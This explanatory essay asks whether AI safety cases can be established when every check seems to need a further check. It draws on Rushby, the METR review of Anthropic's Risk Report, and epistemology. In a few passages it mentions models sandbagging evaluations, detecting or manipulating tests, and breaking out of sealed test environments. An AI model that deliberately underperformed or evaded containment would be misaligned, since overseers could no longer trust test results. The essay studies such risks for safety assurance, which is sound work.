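# Can an AI safety case be established if every check on it needs a further check?

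## What a safety case is and who checks it

A safety case is an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power stations, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. AI developers took up the idea in the 2020s, mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In the usual arrangement, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. A decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision.

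A safety case needs more than test results. Even a developer who has followed every recommended practice has to explain why those practices make this particular system safe enough. The burden of proof is on the writer, and Buhl and colleagues say the reader should assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

### The parts

The top claim of a safety case is its overall conclusion. It is usually too broad to test directly, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims, and those into narrower ones, until each is specific enough to test against evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence, such as data, test results and simulations, establishes the facts that support the claims. An argument step gives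 the reason for thinking that the sub-claims or evidence below a claim support it. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as which version of the system it covers, who can use the system, by what means and for how long.

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) divides the steps of an argument into two kinds. In an evidential step, someone decides whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a sub-claim as settled. In a reasoning step, someone decides whether the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. Rushby, a computer scientist whose examples come mostly from aircraft software, wants reasoning steps to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. All the uncertainty would then be in the evidential steps. He calls this proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.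 In ordinary practice, reasoning steps, like evidential ones, provide strong support but not proof.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Rushby likens defeaters to hazards, since a reviewer can ask how an argument might fail much as an engineer asks how a machine might. He recommends looking for them deliberately, because people tend to look for whatever confirms what they already believe.

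### A small example

Suppose a developer has built a modest model and wants to offer it to the public as a chat assistant on its website. The developer first wants to show that the model will not give attackers material help in breaking into computer systems, meaning enough help to bring someone with technical skills but no security training up to the level of an apprentice in computer security. The case below is a much simpler adaptation of the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), and its numbers are invented.

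| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model on the website gives attackers no material help. |
| Sub-claim A | The model gives no material help in finding weaknesses in software. |
| Sub-claim B | The model gives no material help in exploiting those weaknesses. |
| Reasoning step | Finding and exploiting weaknesses are the only routes to material help, so A and B together yield the top claim. |
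| Evidence | Untrained volunteers using the model solved, on average, 9 of 40 finding exercises and 6 of 40 exploiting exercises. Apprentices without the model solved 20 of each. |
| Evidential step | The exercises resemble real attacks closely enough for the scores to carry over. |
| Scope | This version of the model, used through the website, for one year. |
| Email defeater | The model might help in another way, by writing convincing fraudulent emails. |
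| Skilled-attacker defeater | A skilled attacker might connect the model to other software and get far more out of it than the volunteers did. |
| Sandbagging defeater | The model might have performed below its real ability during the trials. |

The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scoring is easy because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

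The email defeater challenges the reasoning step, because A and B don't cover fraudulent emails. The developer could run a third trial on these emails, or narrow the top claim to attacks on software. To allow for the skilled attacker, the developer could lower the pass mark from 20 to, say, 12, so that a model passes only with a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds for a similar reason.

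Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with. The developer can train the model on worked solutions and see whether its scores rise sharply, but Goemans and colleagues concede that such training can fail to bring out an ability the model has. In 2024 they thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more cautious in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It expects to keep being able to argue that its systems will not carry out serious sabotage, but gives no guarantee, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If the developer in the example investigates the doubt, cannot remove it and accepts the remaining risk, it stays on the record as a residual doubt.

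Goemans and colleagues call this pattern an inability argument, because it claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. It is the simplest kind of AI safety case, but it tends to stop working as AI advances. Once tests show that a model without safeguards gives real help, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such a case, and many of its sub-claims concern people and procedures. The testers who try to get round the safeguards must be more competent, on average, than the novice attackers they stand in for. The model must behave the same way in the tests as it will in use. If the estimated risk starts rising, the developer must bring it back down within about a month.

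The strongest current models are well past the inability stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting teams of them to break out of the company's own sealed test environments, a test that would reveal little about the environments' security if the models were bad at attacking. The example uses a weaker model because the parts of the safety case are the same and easier to see.

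### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. Rushby traces them to the years after the 1957 accident at the Windscale reactor site, and a 1965 Act gave them legal force. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that under the Act a plant needs a licence before it can operate, and that an adequate safety case is a standard condition of the licence. The early cases were prose narratives about a design. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied on computers for functions including emergency shutdown, and the engineers found they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the goal.

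In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods to them. The offshore oil industry kept its older permit system until July 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. By November 1995, operators had finished putting the new system in place, and each installation needed an accepted safety case before it could operate, according to *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996).

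Rushby writes that serious offshore accidents, meaning those that operators must report, fell by more than 75% within a decade. A fall after a reform is weak evidence that the reform caused it. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

AI researchers borrowed the idea from these industries, and developers followed. Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as "an assessable argument" that severe risks from a model's critical capabilities have been reduced to an acceptable level, and required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before the model's general release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a safety case to help assess the remaining risk once a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. OpenAI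 said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases too.

Anthropic took a slightly different approach. Its earlier policy called for an "affirmative case" on the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, once a model crossed a set threshold of research ability. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be confident of this, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Later that month it rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it now promises every three to six months. A Risk Report covers much the same topics as a safety case: threats, capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk. But in a Risk Report Anthropic may find that a model poses significant risk and argue that the benefits justify it, whereas the writer of a safety case has to argue that the system is safe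 enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI values the added transparency but observes that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Some safety engineers doubt that AI safety cases keep much of the original method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers in established industries start writing the safety case when development begins and continue until the system is retired, while AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release. The paper gives the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that test planes do not crash is only part of the argument.

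### Testing, review, certification and accreditation

People use "checking" for several different jobs. Whoever ran the volunteer trials in the example was testing the model itself. A reviewer examines the safety case and may never use the model. She asks whether 40 exercises are enough, whether the volunteers resemble real attackers, and whether anyone has considered emails.

A certifier formally vouches, in its own name, that a system or a case meets a stated requirement. In American civil aviation, Rushby writes, the Federal Aviation Administration first agrees with the manufacturer on which regulations and special conditions apply to a new aircraft type, and the manufacturer then proposes how to satisfy them. A regulator that formally accepts a safety case acts much like a certifier. For offshore installations, acceptance also bound the operator. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator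 had accepted a case, it was an offence to run the installation in any way other than the one the case described.

In accreditation, a further body examines such things as the certifier's staff, methods and financial ties, then formally recognises the certifier as competent and impartial. The accreditor could do this without knowing about the chat assistant.

Most of these arrangements do not yet exist for AI. Lee and colleagues describe a future in which developers build safety cases with one set of tools, government bodies or accredited third parties validate them with another, and a registry stores the results. At Anthropic, for now, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The company commits to outside review when a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and the public version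 omits important information. The reviewer then publishes comments but does not certify the report. Anthropic looks for reviewers with relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial stake in the company, which are roughly the criteria an accreditor would use. Anthropic chooses the reviewers itself, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board. It says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review.

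### Three levels of question

Someone deciding about the chat assistant can ask the first-order question of whether the model is safe, which concerns what would happen if attackers used it. They can then ask whether the case shows that the model is safe, which depends on the trials and on the steps from the trials to the top claim. They can also ask whether the reviewer is fit to judge the case, which means that she knows enough about computer attacks, has seen the underlying data and is free to give an unwelcome answer. Checks on the case, or on an earlier check, are higher-order checks.

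The answer to one of these questions can be favourable when the answer to another is not. Wilkinson writes that regulators met well-managed installations whose poor safety cases did not do them justice, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. The same could happen with the chat assistant. If the exercises were so obscure that almost nobody could solve them, with or without help, low scores would show very little, and the case would be bad even if the model were harmless. If the model was sandbagging, the top claim would be false, though a careful reader might find nothing wrong with the case. A reviewer who knows nothing about security might approve a perfectly good case, and her verdict would be correct but would give others little reason to rely on the case. More trials would help answer the question about the model, and often the question about the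 case, but they would not show whether the reviewer knew what to look for.

Whoever vouches for the reviewer is also carrying out a check, and can do it badly. If every check needs a further check before anyone may rely on it, the series never ends, and it is hard to see how a developer or auditor could ever be justified in calling a safety case established. Yet for decades regulators have accepted safety cases and let reactors and oil platforms run based on them.

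## What it means for a safety case to be established

An engineer who calls a safety case established may mean that the system is safe, that the argument for its safety is sound, that someone, such as a board or a regulator, is justified in relying on that argument, or only that an official body has certified it. Some of these can be true when others are not, so whether anyone can establish a safety case depends on which is meant.

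### Safe, sound, relied on, certified

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant had released it without running any trials, and attackers had got nothing useful out of it. The assistant would have been safe, but there would have been no sound argument for its safety, no certificate, and no good reason for anyone to rely on it.

Whether a sound argument guarantees safety depends on what "sound" means. Logicians call an argument sound if its steps are valid and its premises are true, so its conclusion must also be true. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses a weaker standard because nobody can look up whether the premises are true. He requires, among other things, that the evidence for each premise meet a set threshold of strength. The developer's trials could meet that condition and still mislead if the volunteers were, by chance, unusually poor at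 the exercises. The argument would then be sound by Rushby's standard even though the model was unsafe. And if the company never showed the case to a regulator, the regulator would have no grounds for relying on it, however good it was.

People can also be justified in relying on a bad argument. A board of directors might accept the verdict of a reviewer who has judged forty earlier cases well. If she misreads a column of results in the forty-first, the argument fails and the system may be dangerous, but the board was still justified in relying on her verdict.

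Certification is the easiest to confirm, since the certifier issues a document, but the certifier may be wrong. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic control system called MCAS pushed their noses down. Rushby writes that, as far as anyone knows, the MCAS software met its requirements. The flaws were in the requirements, and Boeing had apparently not taken much care over the guideline for checking them.

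### METR's review of the automated R&D section

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first of the regular reports the company now promises, provides a real AI example. One section covers the danger that AI models could automate research and development (R&D), speeding up technology enough to upset the balance of power or to let models with dangerous goals do enormous harm. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as very low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating research in key fields. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understood that field best.

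Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to the claim that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. In one internal suite, the model reached or nearly reached the top of the scale on most tasks. In another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher only if it had scored below 0.6. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, which asked whether, with better supporting software, the model had more than an even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

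In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material for the review, including the survey questions. METR's main complaint about the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

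A measure that Rushby recommends makes the problem clearer. Evidence E supports a claim C only so far as it discriminates between C and its opposite, and the measure is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is near zero for weak evidence and cannot exceed 1. Let C be the claim that the chance of replacement is below 1%, and take a real chance of about 30% as the alternative. With invented numbers, suppose that all the staff would tick "below 50%" with probability 0.9 if C were true and 0.6 if it were not. The measure comes to 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2. Had the form offered "below 1%", the probabilities of everyone ticking that might be 0.8 and 0.1, which gives about 0.78. METR recommended adding just such an option.

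METR also looked at how Anthropic had arrived at "none". Five of the 16 people had at first given a different answer. Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR saw no sign that this put strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR prepared a second version of its review without this complaint, because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

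METR treated the survey's small sample and framing as minor issues. Staff were told on the form that the survey was a main input to deciding whether stricter safety measures applied, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was more concerned about whether people can judge such things well, because its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work.

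METR had objections to Anthropic's reasoning that better survey data would not have resolved. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It had also overlooked partial automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while humans only chose the direction of research.

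For each main claim, METR separately rated how well Anthropic's reasoning supported it and whether METR itself agreed. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It marked itself "Uncertain" on the step between them, that the model's inability was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

So METR accepted the conclusion but judged the evidence for it "inadequate to establish this". It would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent further details that helped, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company.

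The months of public use could not have helped anyone deciding in February whether to release the model. They are also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, because a model would probably automate AI research first inside an AI company, where outsiders might not hear of it. But METR also based its view on tests, which are a different kind of evidence about the same claim.

METR was therefore justified in believing Anthropic's top claim, but not in relying on Anthropic's case for it. Nobody had certified anything either. METR was publishing an opinion, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the trial arrangement, although it requested no redactions.

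In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company's early warning threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then.

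### Indefeasibility

Rushby wants a standard that rules out being right by luck. He begins with a puzzle in which Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that this is the time. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time. A safety reviewer would object that she never considered whether the clock was working.

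Some philosophers respond that knowledge requires an indefeasible justification, one with no defeaters. Rushby applies this to safety cases. By his standard, nothing that anyone might still learn should overturn the case or, as a more realistic test, we should be unable to think of anything that would.

A safety case can be established without perfect evidence. Forty exercises are only a sample of possible attacks, but the developer can run more if forty are too few. Rushby calls such limits graduated and asks the developer to manage them. The developer has to eliminate what he calls a noetic defeater, which undermines the evidence altogether. An example is testing one version of the model and releasing another. In METR's review, the 16-person sample is a graduated weakness, while partial automation is a gap in the argument that more respondents would not have closed.

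In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) later built a more softly worded version of the standard into a general method for writing and judging cases. The developer must have dealt with every identified doubt, and there must be "no credible doubts" left that would change the conclusion. Residual doubts are allowed if the developer has examined and knowingly accepted them. Anthropic's section did not meet this standard, because METR raised several credible doubts that the company had not dealt with. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

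One good unanswered objection is enough to show that a case has failed, but it is much harder to show that a case has passed. Read literally, the standard requires that no damaging information exists anywhere, which only someone who knew everything could confirm. Rushby admits that full knowledge is out of reach, so he limits the standard to what we can imagine. A reviewer can tell whether she has run out of objections, but a reviewer with little imagination runs out early and would pass almost any case.

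Defeaters can also have defeaters. In an example Rushby borrows, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom is away and that the thief must be his identical twin, which would defeat the accusation. But she has dementia and there is no twin, so her claim is itself defeated. The standard therefore has to demand that no *undefeated* defeaters remain, which Rushby concedes "seems to invite an infinite regress". Here he departs from the philosophers. He thinks that, in practice, people who have built a truly thorough case can deal with new objections quickly, because they will have already considered them and recorded the answers.

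The word "credible" spares the developer from answering every far-fetched objection, but it may not solve the problem. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it revised the February rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

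Anthropic then had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. Most of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. So the gap probably did little harm, but it was new information that changed the assessment.

Whether the February assessment met the standard depends on what counts as a credible doubt. If a doubt is credible only once someone has raised it, the assessment may well have met the standard. People can check whether a case meets this version, but it is too easy to meet and would not have protected anyone from this mistake. If a doubt is credible whenever a competent reviewer would have taken it seriously, the assessment failed. This stricter version would have prevented the mistake, but no reviewer in February could have known whether the case met it.

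Bloomfield and Rushby do not clearly choose between the two. They also write that indefeasibility is lost when there "may be doubts that we do not know about". After finding the gap, Anthropic said it now thought it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". By Bloomfield and Rushby's wording, the company's cases cannot be indefeasible, and probably no one else's can be either.

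Rushby's practical answer to unknown unknowns applies when a developer argues that a system is safe because it has dealt with every hazard. The developer must state, as a separate claim, that its list of hazards is complete, and give evidence of how it made the list, how diligently it did so, and how well the method has worked before. For the filters, Anthropic would have had to claim that it had listed every route by which people reached its models. A reviewer could then have asked how it had compiled the list, and might have found the contractors' platforms. This is an advantage over leaving the assumption of completeness unstated.

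A safety case works best where there is a long record to consult. Rushby points out that investigators have never attributed a catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft to software assured to the strictest aviation standard. AI developers have no comparable record. Rushby also says that assurance depends on being able to know and list the possibilities, and he sees machine-learning systems as a challenge to this because their internal structure is opaque. He hopes engineers can gather some of the evidence while a system is running.

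Indefeasibility is therefore more useful as a guide for reviewers and developers than as a test that a case can be known to have passed. It requires reviewers to search for objections and developers to answer each one in writing. When the search ends, someone still has to decide whether the remaining doubts matter, and Rushby accepts that this decision is "a purely human judgment".

### Established for whom, and for which decision?

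Whoever judges whether a safety case is established has certain information and a certain decision to make. This is a reason to say that a case is only ever established for a particular person or body and a particular decision.

The decision matters because higher stakes require more evidence. In aviation, for example, the software guideline that Rushby discusses requires developers to meet 71 objectives for the most critical software but only 26 for Level D, the least demanding level he lists. Similarly, test results that could justify a trial of a chat assistant with fifty employees might be far too little to justify releasing it to the public.

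The audience matters because people have different evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. Even a single auditor can have different access at different times. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it. For the November review of another part, METR also had extensive unpublished data. The same case could be established for METR with one level of access and not with the other.

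The obvious objection is that whether a system is safe does not depend on what anyone believes about it. If the chat assistant helps attackers, it does so even if the developer and its board reasonably believed it was safe. A safety case is also supposed to convince people other than its author. If "established for us" is good enough, a developer only has to convince itself.

Developers can also adjust the decision or the standard to suit the evidence. Anthropic's trigger for stronger measures against novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026 it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such people significant help, but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold. The change may have had good reasons, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic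 Risk Report*, argues that developers should honour such thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because they will find rationalisations as they hurry to release. He also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions. If they don't, a developer can largely decide afterwards what its evidence was good enough for.

These are good objections to letting the developer choose the standard. They are weaker objections to the idea that what a person is justified in relying on depends on that person's evidence. The stakes, including those for people outside the company, can determine how strong the evidence must be, and the developer can commit to that standard before the results come in. Whether a given body has evidence that strong is then a factual question, which the body can get wrong. For example, Anthropic thought its survey supported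 more than it did, and METR could show this by pointing to the boxes on the form.

A safety case is therefore best called "established" only when a given person or body is justified in relying on it for a given decision. In this sense, the February section on automated R&D was not established for an outsider who had only the published report, at least as support for a rating of very low. It was not established for METR either, though METR had good grounds of its own for the conclusion. If Anthropic had added METR's test results and answered the point about partial automation, the amended case might have been established for METR by May. Most members of the public could not have checked the unpublished parts of that case, so they would have had to take METR's word for them and would have needed some reason to think METR was competent and free to say what it found.

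## The regress argument, premise by premise

A member of the public who takes METR's word needs a reason to think METR is competent. If the reason is that another body has vouched for METR, someone must vouch for that body too. The regress argument extends this worry into an apparent proof that nobody can ever establish a safety case.

1. A safety case is established for a person only if that person is justified in believing that the case is sound.
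2. A person is justified in believing that a case is sound only if the case has passed a check.
3. A check helps a person only if that person is justified in believing that the check was sound.
4. A person is justified in believing that a check was sound only if it has passed a further check.
5. A chain of checks justifies nothing if it ends in something unchecked, runs in a circle or goes on for ever.

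It follows that no safety case is established for anyone.

For the chat assistant, the chain might start with the reviewer who approves the safety case. A senior colleague checks her work, an accreditor inspects the firm that employs them both, and a ministry audits the accreditor. Under premises 3 and 4, the ministry's audit doesn't count unless somebody has audited the ministry, and if it doesn't count, neither do the checks below it.

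The premises apply to more than AI. If they were all true, nobody would ever have been justified in relying on a reactor or a set of bathroom scales. Most people will conclude that at least one premise is false, but it matters which one, because that affects how much checking a developer still has to do.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 2 is a sensible rule in safety work because authors tend to find what they hope to find, though someone might object that a careful author can be justified before anybody else has looked at the case. The problems are in premises 3, 4 and 5. Premises 3 and 4 together require a further check on every check, so they already rule out a chain that ends with an unchecked check. Anyone who claims that a chain may simply stop therefore has to reject premise 3 or premise 4 as well as part of premise 5.

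### Premise 3: being justified and knowing it

Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), argues that premises of this sort rest on confusing being justified in believing something with being justified in believing that one is justified. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain, even though it has no concept of evidence and so can't have a view on whether the chain is good evidence for a walk. A man who has never wondered whether his local newspaper is reliable can still learn the local news from it, as long as it is reliable.

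Alston considers a regress very like the one above. A belief is justified only if it satisfies some valid principle of justification. It then seems that the believer must be justified in supposing that there is such a principle, and this second belief needs a principle too, and so on. Alston answers that the first belief needs only the principle, not a belief about it, so "the regress never gets started." A person who also wants to be justified in believing that she is justified needs a suitable principle one level up, but again no belief about that principle.

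On this view, premise 3 requires too much. The reviewer's check of the chat assistant's case has to *be* sound, meaning that she understands computer attacks, has seen the real data and has reasoned properly. If so, she is justified in believing that the case is sound, even if she has never asked how good a reviewer she is. Alston draws a comparison with food. Cardboard won't nourish anyone, but a good meal may still nourish a person who hasn't checked that it isn't cardboard.

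Premise 3 would be better supported if anyone who knows something also knew that they know it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended this principle in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He used "know" in a strong sense, in which a person who knows something would not change her mind about it however much more she learned. This sense is close to the indefeasibility that Rushby wants from a safety case.

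Even if the principle is true, it supports the regress less than one might expect. If the first level of knowledge automatically brings the second, nobody needs a further check to reach it, so there would be infinitely many levels without any extra work.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that the principle is false. He imagines a man judging the height of a distant tree by eye. The argument works equally well for a reviewer who skims 10,000 logged conversations and forms an impression of how many gave an attacker real help. Suppose the true number is 300. Her impression is too rough to tell any number from the one next to it, and she knows this about herself. So, for every number n, she knows the following:

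(a) If the true number is n − 1, I do not know that it is not n.

She also knows that the number is not 10,000, because plenty of the conversations were obviously harmless. Now add Hintikka's principle.

(b) She knows that the number is not 10,000.

(c) By the principle, she knows that she knows this.

(d) By (a), if the number were 9,999, she would not know it. But she knows that she knows it. She can therefore work out, and so come to know, that the number is not 9,999.

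The same steps take her from 9,999 to 9,998. After 9,700 rounds she knows that the number is not 300. But it is 300, and nobody can know something false.

These assumptions can't all be true. Williamson keeps (a) and the assumption that people know what they competently deduce from things they know, so he rejects Hintikka's principle. Some defenders of the principle reject (a) instead, and a critic could also doubt whether the reviewer still knows the conclusion after 9,700 deductions if each adds a little uncertainty. The argument is about knowledge, while premise 3 is about justified belief, which can be false, so the last contradiction doesn't carry over directly. The result would still be absurd, because the reviewer would be justified in ruling out every number in turn.

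A simple model of margins for error shows how fast the levels run out. Suppose the reviewer knows a claim about the number only if the claim would still be true if the number were up to 50 higher or lower. The true number is 300, the developer's limit is 450, and the claim is that the number is below the limit.

- She knows the claim, because 350 is below 450.
- She knows that she knows it, because each further level uses up another 50, and 400 is still below 450.
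- She does not reach a third level, because 450 is not below 450.

Even if the true number were zero, she could not get beyond the eighth level. So no reviewer or instrument with a margin of error could satisfy a demand for every level at once, however good the safety case.

### What a certifier owes to others

This is little help to a board that has to choose between two reviewers. Suppose both are confident and untested, and only one is reliable. By Alston's reasoning, the reliable one may well be justified in her verdict and the other not. But the board can't tell which is which, so it could pick the reliable one only by luck.

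Laurence BonJour made a similar complaint in 1980 with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. BonJour thought it irrational of Norman to trust his visions. *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* makes the same complaint about people who pride themselves on giving reasons. It argues that if they follow Alston, they escape the sceptic only by becoming fideists, people who rest their beliefs on faith.

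Alston accepts much of this when one person relies on another. Discussing the philosopher Bruce Aune, he agrees that I am justified in accepting your report that p only if I am justified in supposing that you are justified in believing p, because "My access to p is through your access." So premise 3 is true of the board, which takes the reviewer's word, but not of the reviewer, who examines the case herself.

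This doesn't restart the regress. The board needs a justified belief about the reviewer, but by the same reasoning that belief only has to be well founded. The board doesn't also have to be justified in believing that the belief is well founded. If the board has its own grounds for trusting her, the chain has one extra link. If it trusts her because an accreditor does, the chain has two extra links. There is one link for each person whose word someone is taking, and the number of such people is finite.

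Alston distinguishes being justified from *showing* that one is justified. Most people need only the first, but a certifier must do both, because other people will act on what the certifier signs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that an outsider may struggle to trust an AI developer's probability estimates if they are subjective or the reasoning behind them is hidden. The outsider then can't tell whether the estimates are good.

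In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) propose that evaluators finish by writing a "sentencing statement", which they sometimes call the "case about the case". It explains how the evaluators understand the system, what they think of the case, and whether to deploy. Evaluators are expected to understand why the system is supposed to be safe and to dig deeper in a few places, but not to redo the developers' work or examine every detail. Bloomfield and Rushby don't ask for a further case about the statement itself. Because the statement gives reasons, readers who find them poor can object to something specific.

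### Premise 4: trusting a check that nobody has checked

Under premise 4, only a further check can justify trust in a check, but a track record is an obvious alternative. If the reviewer has approved forty earlier systems, and all forty have run for years without trouble, the board has some reason to trust her forty-first verdict even though nobody has checked it.

Rushby suggests something similar for whole safety cases. A developer could support confidence in one case with a second case, based largely on what happened to earlier systems assured in the same way. This evidence differs in kind from another review because it consists of flights and failures rather than someone's opinion of an argument.

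Forty good verdicts are weaker evidence than they sound. A reviewer who got one verdict in twenty wrong would still have about a 13% chance of getting forty in a row right, if her mistakes were independent. A wrong approval also comes to light only if the system later fails, and a rare kind of disaster may not happen until long after she has retired. A defender of premise 4 could add that whoever compiled the record may have done it badly. That is sometimes a good reason to look at the record again, but the premise requires that an unexamined record be worth nothing, and that doesn't follow.

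Some philosophers go further and defend trusting others by default. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person is entitled to accept what others present to her as true, so long as she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. Applying this to a developer's top claim would be reckless, because the developer wants the system released and bears the burden of proof.

Default trust seems more reasonable further down the chain of checks. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues imagine an insulin pump whose designers typed up the design in a commercial word processor, which could have corrupted the document. In their sample argument, they accept this risk without auditing the word processor, because nobody has reported such a fault in it and tests of the finished pump would probably expose any error that mattered. But an ordinary word processor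 has many users who would have complained about such a fault. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a tool that an AI company had written last month to score its own transcripts.

Bloomfield and Rushby would also let a safety case use well-known methods without defending them again. Aircraft engineers, for example, have a standard measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the decisions in a program. Someone writing a safety case with this measure has to show that it suits the job and that the engineers applied it properly. The writer need not defend the theory behind the measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as amounting to a "pre-certified" part of the case. Specialists have already checked the theory, and the writer relies on their work instead of commissioning another check.

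Much of the appeal of premise 4 comes from treating the absence of a check as if it were a reason for doubt. If the board learned that the reviewer had misread a column of figures in each of her last two reports, it would have a defeater. Learning that nobody has gone over her latest report would not give it one, because that is a fact about what other people have been doing and is true of good and bad reports alike.

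On the measure of evidence that Rushby recommends, a missing audit and a refused audit can score differently. If nobody has the budget for audits, sound and unsound reports are equally likely to go unaudited, so the lack of an audit scores zero as evidence that a report is unsound. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would turn away an auditor 40% of the time if its review was bad and only 10% of the time if its review was good. A refusal then scores (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.6.

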